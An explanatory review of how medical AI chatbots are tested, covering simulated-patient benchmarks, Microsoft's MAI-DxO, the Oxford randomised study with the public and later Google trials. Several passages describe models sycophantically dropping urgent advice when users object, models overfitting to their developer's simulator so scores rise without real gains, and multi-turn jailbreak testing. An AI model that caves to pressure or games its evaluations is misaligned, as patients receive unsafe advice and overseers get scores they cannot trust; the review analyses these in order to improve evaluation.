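The test maker writes a case file and hides it from the model being tested. For the 55-year-old man with chest pain, the file and the rules for revealing it might look like this.

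| Fact in the case file | When the simulated patient reveals it |
|---|---|
| Discomfort in his chest, which he puts down to indigestion | In his first message |
| It burns a little and began after dinner | When the model asks what it feels like or when it began |
| His left arm felt heavy when he climbed the stairs | When the model asks whether it spreads or gets worse with effort |
| He has been sweating | When the model asks about other symptoms |
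| His father had a heart attack | When the model asks about his family |

Suppose the model starts by asking what the discomfort feels like. He answers that it burns a little and came on after dinner, which is true but makes indigestion seem more likely. A weak model recommends an antacid and ends the conversation. A better one asks whether the discomfort spreads, learns about his arm, and tells him to call an ambulance.

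The sweating and the father never came up in the better model's conversation, and they didn't need to. Once the patient has mentioned the arm, more questions only delay the ambulance, so giving credit for every fact uncovered would reward the wrong behaviour. A sensible grader would read the whole transcript, judge the final advice first, and then check whether the decisive question was asked and how long it took.

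The stopping rule also affects the result. Some tests end when the model commits to an answer, and others cut it off. *AIPatient Arena* (2026), which builds its cases from health records, does both. It tells the model to ask one question at a time, finish early if it knows enough, and stop by the 15th turn. It also tells the model which turn it has reached. A chatbot talking to the public has no turn counter, and the person may leave after two questions.

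### Exam cases turned into conversations

CRAFT-MD and AgentClinic had established medical tests with simulated patients by 2024. In CRAFT-MD, one language model played the patient in an exam-style case and another graded the tested model's diagnosis. AgentClinic added an agent that supplied test results, and it let researchers give the patient or the doctor biases. Models of that period, such as GPT-4, diagnosed less accurately from a conversation than from the complete written case. Those scores are now out of date, but researchers still use the cases.

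*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) measured how much a model could gain from asking questions. The open model Qwen3-30B had to answer immediately after receiving either the opening information or the full case.

| Cases | Opening information only | Full case | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT-MD | 69% | 91% | 22 |
| MedQA, development set | 60% | 88% | 28 |
| MedQA, test set | 58% | 86% | 28 |

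The model was right more often than not without asking anything. These are exam cases, so answer options and typical patterns probably helped. A model that scores 70% on CRAFT-MD cases after a long interview may therefore have learned almost nothing from it. A more informative figure is the share of the gap that the interview closes,

(*c* − *l*) / (*f* − *l*),

where *c* is accuracy after the conversation, *l* is accuracy with the opening information and *f* is accuracy with the full case. For this model, 70% on CRAFT-MD would close about 5% of the gap, while 72% on the MedQA test set would close half of it. Any simulation that reports only *c* leaves out the two numbers needed to interpret it.

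*MedRoundsQA* (2026) also converted exam vignettes into consultations and compared fifteen models on the same cases in both forms. Accuracy was much lower in the consultations. It stopped improving after about 6 to 12 turns, even though the models kept asking more relevant questions. In matched simulations, resident physicians (doctors in specialty training) were nearly twice as accurate as the models and used fewer turns.

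The models often stopped early, hedged instead of committing to a diagnosis, and missed the findings that would have distinguished one diagnosis from another. In the chest-pain case, "When did it begin?" is relevant, but heartburn and a heart attack can both begin after dinner, so the question about the arm distinguishes them better. A rubric that gives points for relevant questions would probably not reveal this weakness.

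### Microsoft's simulation of difficult diagnoses

The best-known recent simulation, which Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, gave the opposite result for physicians. It tested MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

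The reference materials were textbooks and online sources. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reported that physicians without them scored 22% on the hard cases. Looking things up may therefore have added about 14 points. The physicians worked alone, and no specialists took part. In practice, a generalist would refer patients like these to a specialist.

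*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains the design. The researchers turned 304 published cases into interactive ones, each starting with two or three sentences about the patient. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file, including the diagnosis, and releases a finding only in response to a specific question or test order. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results.

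Physicians and models kept ordering tests that the original articles didn't mention. At first the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available", which revealed that they were on the wrong track. The researchers then had it invent plausible results instead. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. The invented results may still be too helpful, because real tests are sometimes misleading, and a Gatekeeper that is given the diagnosis and has to stay consistent with it is unlikely to invent a misleading result.

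Another model, the Judge, scored each final diagnosis on a five-point scale for how well it matched the published one. A score of 4 or 5, meaning treatment would stay largely the same, counted as correct. Physicians checked 112 of these verdicts and disagreed with five, mostly because they thought the verdicts were too strict.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks the others' work. In the 2025 version, the panel raised the accuracy of OpenAI's o3, already a strong model, from 78.6% to 81.9% and cut the average cost of tests and visits from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Weaker models gained more accuracy. According to Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику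 лікарів у складних випадках*, much of the improvement in the *Science* data also came from stronger underlying models, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results.

Physicians lost badly here but won easily in *MedRoundsQA*, probably mainly because the cases differed. The journal picks hard, instructive cases with diagnoses from across the whole of medicine, so a model's breadth of knowledge matters more than skill at interviewing. Exam cases involve better-known diseases, and a resident who knows them can concentrate on asking the right question. The systems also differed, since Microsoft used some of the strongest models available at the time and organised them for the task. Neither result shows whether models or doctors are better at taking a history in general.

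The hard cases have a more basic limitation as a test of public chatbots, because none of the patients is healthy or has a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure false alarms, and a system that suspected a rare disease in everyone would do rather well. The physicians in the 2025 version also ordered 7.2 tests per case, slightly more than the 6.6 questions they asked, while someone using a chatbot at home can't order tests such as biopsies. Nori and colleagues included a version of MAI-DxO that could only ask questions, which is closer to a chatbot, but the headline figures come from versions that could order tests.

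Google has run a similar comparison for treatment. Its conversational system AMIE matched 21 primary care doctors in reasoning about managing a disease over time, and its treatments and tests were more accurate than theirs, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能:患者管理のための医療用AIモデル* (2026). This comparison also used scenarios, and the researchers concluded that AMIE needs more study before doctors use it in care.

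### What goes wrong over several turns

A model that settles on a diagnosis too early doesn't gather the facts that would contradict it. In one of Microsoft's cases, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 treated a toxic reaction to antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795. The case shows how one missing question can lead to unnecessary tests and a wrong diagnosis, but Nori and colleagues chose it to illustrate their system's strengths, so it doesn't show how often the panel does better than o3 alone.

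Models can also give way when a user insists on something false. This tendency to agree with users is called sycophancy. A friend's reassurance shifted some of ChatGPT Health's borderline answers, and a multi-turn test can apply more pressure. After the model recommends an ambulance, the simulated man might say that he has had heartburn for years, then that his wife agrees with him, and then that he only wants to know which antacid is best. The grader records whether the model drops its advice and after how many objections.

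Even a small chance of backing down at each objection grows over a long conversation. If a model has a 5% chance each time, it will have backed down in about 23% of conversations after five objections (1 − 0.95⁵).

Such a test also needs cases in which the user is right. Suppose the man replies that he has just come home from the emergency department, where doctors ruled out a heart attack, and that the pain hasn't changed. A good model would ask what they told him and reconsider. A model that just repeated "call an ambulance" would get a perfect score for resisting pressure while ignoring the most important fact in the conversation.

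Losing track of earlier details is easier to test, because the transcript contains the right answer. In *AIPatient Arena*, the model has to record every clinical detail the patient mentioned, under headings such as symptoms, family history and allergies, and enter "Not available" for anything missing. Comparing this record with the transcript reveals both forgotten and invented facts. The model receives the whole conversation again at every turn, so forgetting in this test means failing to use information that is still in its input.

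But a model can give wrong advice even when the record is correct. The man might mention in his second answer that aspirin once gave him a bleeding ulcer. Ten turns later, a model could list the ulcer under his medical history and still tell him to chew an aspirin without mentioning the risk, so the grader also has to check the final advice against the record. Forgetting may also contribute to the plateau in *MedRoundsQA*, where extra turns brought more relevant questions but no better diagnoses. The same result would occur if the models remembered every answer but never asked for the decisive finding.

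### Simulated mental-health conversations

Long conversations matter most in mental health, where people may return to the same subject for hours. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work less well in long conversations.

OpenAI's earlier tests used fixed conversations and graded only the reply. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. The share of replies without disallowed content rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on emotional reliance, which OpenAI defines as unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. These gains are large for seven weeks' work, but a test built from earlier failures tends to exaggerate progress.

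In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI instead uses simulated users in conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* uses "mental health" to mean problems such as psychosis and mania. The simulated users are realistic but designed to draw the model into a bad reply. A conversation can therefore go wrong gradually, for instance when a user with a delusion treats a sympathetic answer as confirmation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas.

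The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies. Compliance is a minimum standard. A model that answered every message from a suicidal user with the same hotline number might never break a policy, but the user would probably stop using it. OpenAI wrote the policies, built the simulated users and trained the model, so an outside test is a useful check.

One independent audit with a similar design pairs frontier chatbots with 30 simulated users, each with a particular psychiatric vulnerability and aim in the conversation. OpenAI makes a yes-or-no judgement about policy, while the audit rates the chatbot's turns on 13 kinds of clinical risk. Its 810 conversations produced more than 90,000 ratings, and clinically significant risk occurred with nearly all types of user.

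The audit and OpenAI's card could describe equally safe models, although the audit sounds much more alarming. If the audit rated every reply on all 13 risks, it covered about 6,900 replies, or 230 for each type of user. If 1% of replies were risky and failures were independent, each type of user would have a 90% chance of encountering at least one risky reply (1 − 0.99²³⁰). The audit is good evidence that the problem isn't confined to a few unusual users, but comparing it with OpenAI's scores would require each model's rate of risky replies.

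### Safe messages and safe conversations

OpenAI's measure has the reverse problem, because the share of safe conversations can be much lower than the share of safe replies. If each reply is safe with probability *s* and failures are independent, a conversation with *n* replies has no failures with probability *s*ⁿ. At a score of 99%, about 18% of 20-reply conversations and 63% of 100-reply conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply. To keep 99% of 20-reply conversations free of failures, the model would need a score of 99.95%.

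Failures are unlikely to be independent, though. A model that has accepted a user's delusion in one reply will probably build on it in the next. The table shows how much this matters for 1,000 conversations of 20 replies each. In every row, 200 of the 20,000 replies are unsafe, so the message score is 99%.

| How the unsafe replies are spread | Conversations with an unsafe reply | Conversations without one |
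|---|---|---|
| One in each affected conversation | 200 | 80% |
| Independently | about 182 | 82% |
| Five in each affected conversation | 40 | 96% |
| All 20 replies in each affected conversation | 10 | 99% |

The same score can therefore result from failures in one conversation in five or in one in a hundred. When failures cluster, more conversations are free of them, but the total harm isn't necessarily lower. Forty people who each receive five unsafe replies may come to more harm than 200 who each receive one, particularly if the 200 get better advice in the next message.

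Averaging over messages also gives the most important message no extra weight. Suppose a user chats about work for 19 messages and mentions a plan for suicide in the twentieth. A model that handles only that message badly scores 95%. It would score zero on OpenAI's standard tests, which grade only the final reply, but those tests would not detect a failure in the middle of a conversation if the model recovered by the end. Publishing both the share of safe messages and the share of conversations without a failure would avoid most of this confusion, and a developer that has graded every message already has the data for both.

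OpenAI uses a stricter rule for the multi-turn jailbreak tests in the same card. The model passes only if it withstands every attack in a series of jailbreaks (attempts to trick it into giving harmful help). This makes sense because an attacker needs to succeed only once. A similar argument applies to someone in a suicidal crisis, since one bad reply may be enough to cause harm.

### How lifelike simulated patients are

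Simulated patients are usually more articulate than real ones. They write in full sentences, understand the question and know what "spreading" pain means. Microsoft's Gatekeeper even answers in clinical language, because Nori and colleagues designed it to supply facts about a patient, not to imitate one. Asked about chest pain, it might report pressure behind the breastbone that spreads to the left arm on exertion, where a real patient might write only "just burning".

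Test makers can make simulated patients less articulate. In *MedRoundsQA*, the simulated patients differed in education, fluency and how they presented their occupation, and the models' accuracy varied systematically with these features. An average over only fluent patients would therefore overestimate how well the models serve people who struggle to describe their symptoms.

Simulated patients are also unusually cooperative. In the hand sanitiser case, the patient confessed after one direct question. A real patient in treatment for alcohol withdrawal might well have denied it, and the panel would have had to go back to expensive tests. Simulated users can be given rules that make them skip questions, change the subject or leave, but without data from real conversations, designers have to guess how often this should happen.

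Consistency is harder to judge. A simulated patient answers every question from the same case file, while a real one may say that the pain began last night and later that he had it on Tuesday, so doctors learn to ask again in different words. A test with a consistent patient does not reward a model for doing this and may even penalise the extra turn. On the other hand, the language model that plays the patient can contradict its own case file, and the model under test then loses points for the simulator's error.

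Differences between simulated and real users can also make a test too hard. OpenAI's simulated users are deliberately difficult, which may be why GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results in simulated conversations about self-harm did not recur in trials with actual users.

A developer can also tune its model to its own simulator, even without meaning to. Suppose the simulated man always mentions his arm when the model asks "Is there anything else?" During training, the model will learn that this question earns points, and its score will rise. Real men with heart attacks will often answer "no", so the improvement won't carry over to them. OpenAI says its mental-health simulations have enabled continued improvements in safety. That is a good use for them, but it means the scores no longer come from a test that was kept separate from the model's development.

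Keeping some simulators out of training reduces this problem. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI used attackers that had played no part in the model's training, and half of the prompts in its fixed tests also came from such an attacker. The card describes no similar separation for the mental-health simulations. Testing with simulators kept out of training would show whether GPT-6 Astra's gains extend to unfamiliar simulated users. To learn whether they also extend to real people, researchers would need to give the same cases to simulated and real users and compare the conversations.

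## Randomised studies with members of the public

In a University of Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave ten medical scenarios to language models alone, to simulated users and to 1,298 adults in the UK. People who consulted a model chose the right kind of care no more often than people who looked things up in their usual way, and were worse at naming what might be wrong.

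### How the Oxford study worked

Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best disposition for each, using a five-level scale based on the British health service: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined their lists into an answer key. The scenarios included a common cold, gallstones, a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain).

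Each scenario also described the patient's daily life and medical history, including irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered. In the haemorrhage case, they played a 20-year-old engineering student who suddenly got a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose a level of care and name all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The fourth was a control group, whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, for a total of 600 responses per group. The researchers also gave each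 full scenario directly to each model 60 times.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right disposition afterwards | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

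On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that more than 40% of the answers from people using search tools named a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, and the control group was also more likely to name a serious "red flag" condition.

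The four groups did about equally well on disposition. Together they were right 43% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and all four tended to underestimate the urgency. With 600 responses per group, the study could have missed a true difference of five or six percentage points, so the models may have slightly helped or harmed these decisions.

On a web page about the study, Bean and colleagues write that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". The results for naming conditions fit that claim, but the study found no difference in how well people judged where to go for care, which is what someone with a blood clot in the lungs mainly needs to know.

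### Where the correct answers got lost

GPT-4o named a relevant condition almost every time it was given the full scenario, but in only about two-thirds of its conversations with participants. Only about a third of participants then named one themselves. The rate therefore fell about as much between the full-scenario test and the conversations (29 percentage points) as between the conversations and the participants' own answers (at least 31 points). With Command R+, more than two-thirds of the total fall came in the second step.

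To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario asked Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but did not say where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, according to *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), The Star's reprint of a *New York Times* article.

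The participants had all the facts in front of them. They probably left some out because they didn't know which ones mattered, or because they didn't want to type much. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told *Science News* that people tend to give out information slowly rather than all at once. Doctors deal with this by asking questions, and Andrew Bean, the lead author, told the *New York Times* that chatbots should do the same.

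The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency number. Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. But one participant with the kidney-stone scenario noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms, redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

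Participants then decided which suggestions to believe. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were hardly better than chance at recognising the correct ones. When asked to justify their choices, two participants seemed to have judged the model as they would a person, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

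The scoring rule exaggerates this part of the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, and wrong conditions were not penalised. Participants who copied out everything the model suggested would have scored between 66% and 73%, about twice their actual score. Some may have written down only the most likely condition, although the question asked for all of them. A model answering alone may also list more possibilities than a person would type, which would raise its score. The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% is therefore not a reliable measure of how much medical information was lost.

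The disposition scores don't have this problem, because everyone had to choose one level of care. They fell much less, from 56.3% to under 44.2%, and for Llama 3 the fall could have been due to chance. Even if every participant had described the case perfectly and followed the advice, they would have chosen the right care only a little over half the time.

### Two messages about a brain haemorrhage

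In the study's best-known example, two participants described the haemorrhage scenario to GPT-4o. One wrote that they had "a terrible headache", a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended painkillers and rest in a dark, quiet room. The other participant wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", with a stiff neck, and could not stand the light. GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room or call emergency services, because the cause could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

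Bean told the *New York Times* that "very, very small words make very big differences," but one difference between the two messages was medically important. Bean and colleagues note beside the transcripts that only the second participant mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic sign of a haemorrhage. A doctor, too, would have been more worried by the second message.

The first reply was still dangerous. A bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis however it starts, and GPT-4o reassured the participant without asking how it had started. The two exchanges therefore illustrate a failure to ask a necessary question at least as well as they illustrate inconsistent advice. They also include only one reply to each message, and the same model can answer the same message differently on another try. To measure inconsistency separately, researchers would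 have to send each message many times, along with rewordings that contain the same facts.

### Did exam questions or simulated users predict the results?

Bean and colleagues used the same ten scenarios to check whether tests without human participants would have predicted how well people did. They first selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the relevant conditions, from six on tinnitus to 40 each on pneumonia and anaemia. Ten scenarios, three models and two outcomes gave 60 human results to compare with the exam scores, and the exam score was higher in 56 of the comparisons. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

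A gap between a model's exam scores and its users' results is not surprising, since picking a diagnosis from a short list and choosing a level of care are different tasks. The more important finding is that the two were largely uncorrelated, meaning that the topics on which a model did well in the exam were not generally the ones on which its users did well.

This is direct evidence against using exam scores to predict users' decisions, but it is not very precise. The haemorrhage scenario, for example, had only ten matching questions, and a score of 80% on ten questions has a margin of error of about 25 points either way. Such noise can hide a moderate correlation. The analysis also compared topics, but a hospital or regulator would want to know whether a model with a higher exam score helps its users more, and three models are too few to determine that.

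The second test replaced the participants with simulated users. GPT-4o played the patient, with instructions to use lay language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. It had ten conversations with each of the three models about each scenario, 300 in total.

| | Models alone | With simulated users | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Right disposition | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

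The simulation reproduced a little over half of the loss on conditions and none of the loss on dispositions. The simulated users' results also varied much less than those of real participants with the same model and scenario. For 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one.

The researchers fitted a line relating the human scores to the simulated ones to see whether the simulation at least showed which scenarios were difficult. A slope of 1 would mean that human scores rose by one point for each extra point in the simulation, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship.

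| Model | Slope for disposition | Slope for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

Bean and colleagues call the simulated dispositions "only weakly predictive", which may be slightly harsh for GPT-4o. Because nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, a slope of 0.33 means people were right about 33 percentage points more often in the scenarios the simulated users got right than in those they got wrong. A developer could use that difference to find scenarios worth testing with people, though the margin of error is wide. For conditions, the simulation did not help predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

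These results apply to one simulator with one set of instructions. Simulated patients that differ in education and fluency, like those in *MedRoundsQA*, might behave more like people, but they would need the same check before anyone relied on them.

The study did not include a rubric-graded benchmark, so it provides no direct evidence on whether users make better decisions with a model that scores higher on HealthBench. This is a serious gap because HealthBench is the benchmark developers now report. OpenAI's o3 scored almost twice as high on it as GPT-4o, and a trial comparing the two could have shown whether a difference that large affects users' decisions.

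### Old models, invented symptoms and a control group with a search engine

The most common objection is that the models are old. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. By then, OpenAI had phased out the version of GPT-4o they used. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *New York Times* that current models are significantly better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

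Mahdi responds in Science News that the models' medical knowledge was already so good in 2024 that it would be hard to improve, and that the problem was the interaction with people. This is convincing for naming conditions, which the models alone got right about 95% of the time, but less so for dispositions, which they got wrong in 44% of cases. Asking questions is also part of the interaction, so newer models may have fixed some of what went wrong. But six times a very low rate may still be low, and in *MedRoundsQA* extra questions soon stopped helping.

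Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford University that evaluates AI in medicine, also objected that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health than about a made-up case. This could make them do better or worse than the study's participants. Someone in pain knows where it hurts, can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, and has a stronger motive to get the right answer than a participant paid £2.25. But a sick person may also be frightened or confused, has no written list of the relevant facts, and may have already decided that it is only indigestion. Bean and colleagues used written cases to limit the risk to participants, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the stress of a real emergency.

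All four groups acted out the same cases, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves. Boredom could still skew the comparison, because a bored participant who types one vague sentence gets a poor answer from a chatbot but might still come across the right page on the NHS website.

The control group could search the web, which is a strength if the question is whether chatbots improve on what people already do. But because no group had to manage without help, a tie on disposition doesn't prove the models useless. The result may be specific to Britain, where the NHS website offers free advice written for the public. It may also be hard to repeat, because AI summaries were in limited use in search results in 2024, and a control group searching the web today would probably read AI-written answers too.

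So the exact percentages, the rates of missed questions and bad advice, and possibly the tie with the control group depend on the age of the models. But a test that gives the model the complete case can't measure what happens when a person chooses what to type and which suggestion to believe. This conclusion follows from the design, so it should still hold for newer models. A better model might well reduce the loss from those choices, but its score on complete cases wouldn't show by how much.

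### Newer models and people's own symptoms

Two later randomised studies, both by Google, avoid the problem of invented symptoms. In *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Gemini-based agent between June 2025 and April 2026. In the basic version, which ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the user led the conversation, as Breda and colleagues say users do with all major consumer chatbots. Two other versions asked about the standard topics of a medical history, such as when the symptoms began and what makes them worse. The remaining two chose their own questions.

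Each agent produced a list of possible diagnoses. Participants could report a clinician's diagnosis, and 1,228 did. For 517 of them, clinicians judged whether the agent's top five possibilities included the reported diagnosis. They did in 77.5% of cases for the two versions with standard topics and in 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

All four did significantly better than the basic version, by an average of about 28%. Breda and colleagues don't say whether this difference is relative or in percentage points, so the basic version's accuracy was about 59% if it is relative and 47% if it is in percentage points. Either way, the improvement is large and came from changing how the conversation worked.

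This agrees with the Oxford transcripts. People often leave out facts that a model needs, but many can supply them when asked. The 72% to 78% is closer in kind to the share of Oxford conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition, which was 66% to 73%. The Oxford participants' 34.5% is the share of answers in which they named a relevant condition themselves, so it should not be compared with the 72% to 78%. Breda and colleagues come close to making that comparison when they describe the 34.5% as the AI's accuracy with information from lay people. The best Google agents were only slightly above the Oxford models' 66% to 73%, and the cases and scoring differ too much for a finer comparison.

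The agents' lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same transcripts (odds ratio 2.56). The clinicians could not ask questions, so the comparison covers only how well each interprets a finished conversation. Only about one participant in eleven reported a diagnosis, and some had already received it when they described their symptoms, which may have made their descriptions more useful than a typical first message. Most importantly for the public, the study did not measure what people decided to do, and no group went without an AI agent.

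The other Google study looked at people preparing for a doctor's appointment. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, compared a plain chatbot with an agent that gathered background, explained what to expect and drew up questions for the doctor. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their instructions. The analysis covers 802 adults and 866 conversations. Clinicians rated 272 of the conversations, and participants returned surveys for 460.

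| Share of positive ratings | Plain chatbot | Structured agent |
|---|---|---|
| Participant feels prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Participant knows what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Participant is satisfied with the tool | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Clinician finds every step comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinician finds it fits the patient's situation | 90.4% | 98.9% |
| Clinician finds every step safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |

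All the differences except the one in safety are statistically significant. The same model did much better with different instructions, which suggests, like Breda and colleagues' result, that a benchmark score for the underlying model isn't enough to predict how useful a product will be.

The groups were slightly less comparable than random assignment would suggest. After excluding empty, irrelevant and ineligible conversations, Tan and colleagues kept 46% of conversations with the structured agent but only 37% of those with the plain chatbot. Appointments for acute complaints accounted for 22% of the remaining conversations with the plain chatbot and 12% of those with the structured agent. The gains in feeling prepared and knowing what to ask persisted after adjustment for such differences. The clinicians rated only conversations in which the participant had finished the preparation, so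 their high safety ratings don't cover the 42% that ended early.

Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between clinicians' ratings of a conversation and the participant's own, and concluded that user satisfaction and clinical quality are independent. The evidence for independence is weaker than it sounds, because they tested whether the correlations were clearly above 0.30, and because most ratings were positive, which leaves little variation to correlate. Still, user satisfaction is not a reliable guide to clinical quality, and the Oxford study supports this. Participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had done no better on dispositions and worse on conditions.

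It is still unknown whether the preparation helped at the appointment itself. Two weeks later, only 59 people reported having seen a clinician. About 70% of them in each group had raised the topics they had prepared, but a sample this small could have revealed only a very large difference between the groups.

A Chinese trial comes closest to repeating the Oxford comparison. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, 6,360 people each read one of 48 short cases, guessed the cause and the urgency, and then revised their answers with help from either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine. Researchers can compare the first and revised answers to measure how much each tool improves a person's judgement, which the Oxford design did not allow. The 48 cases are also a much broader sample than Oxford's ten.

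The trial is complete, but the registry entry gives no results. One of the trial's exclusion rules could favour DeepSeek. The researchers exclude people who finish in under six minutes with DeepSeek, but only those who finish in under three with the search engine. If hasty users do worse, this removes more poor results from the DeepSeek group than from the search-engine group.

None of these studies used a frontier model of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The newest model in any of them is Gemini 2.5 Flash, and neither Google study had a comparison group without AI. There is therefore no direct evidence on whether today's best models help people make better decisions than a web search does.

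Time and money are unlikely to prevent such studies. Mahdi's Oxford team collected its data in under eight weeks and paid its 1,298 participants about £2,900 in total, not counting fees and the doctors' time. Most of the delay that made the models look outdated came afterwards. In University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Mahdi compares testing with real users to clinical trials for new medicines, which can take years, but a developer could run a study like his in the weeks before a release. It would need new scenarios, because the Oxford ones are now public and may be in later models' training data.

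## Real questions, clinics and everyday use

The Oxford participants acted out invented cases, but researchers can also test models on questions that people asked for their own reasons. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, tested five systems on questions from MedQA and HealthBench and on 100 queries based on real questions from physicians. Three were general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and two were tools for clinicians (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI). The general models beat the clinical tools on all three sets, according to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*.

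### Two studies with opposite rankings

A panel of three AI models judged the benchmark answers. Peer reviewers objected that general models have been trained on the benchmarks' answers, which could bias such a panel towards those models, so Oermann's team added the real queries. Three physicians from a group of 12 rated each answer to these queries for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written it.

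The makers of the clinical tools rejected the results. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest", saying the researchers had earlier asked for access to its system to build a competitor. Oermann stood by the study and replied that the team had disclosed its relevant interests. UpToDate complained that nobody could reproduce the test on real queries. That complaint seems fair, because the researchers published their rubric and some sample questions but not the full set.

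Later that month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence and showed 149 physicians pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, with the systems' names hidden. A system's win difference is the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost.

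| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

The physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons between the two and less accurate in 14.7%. They saw no difference in accuracy in the remaining 40% or so.

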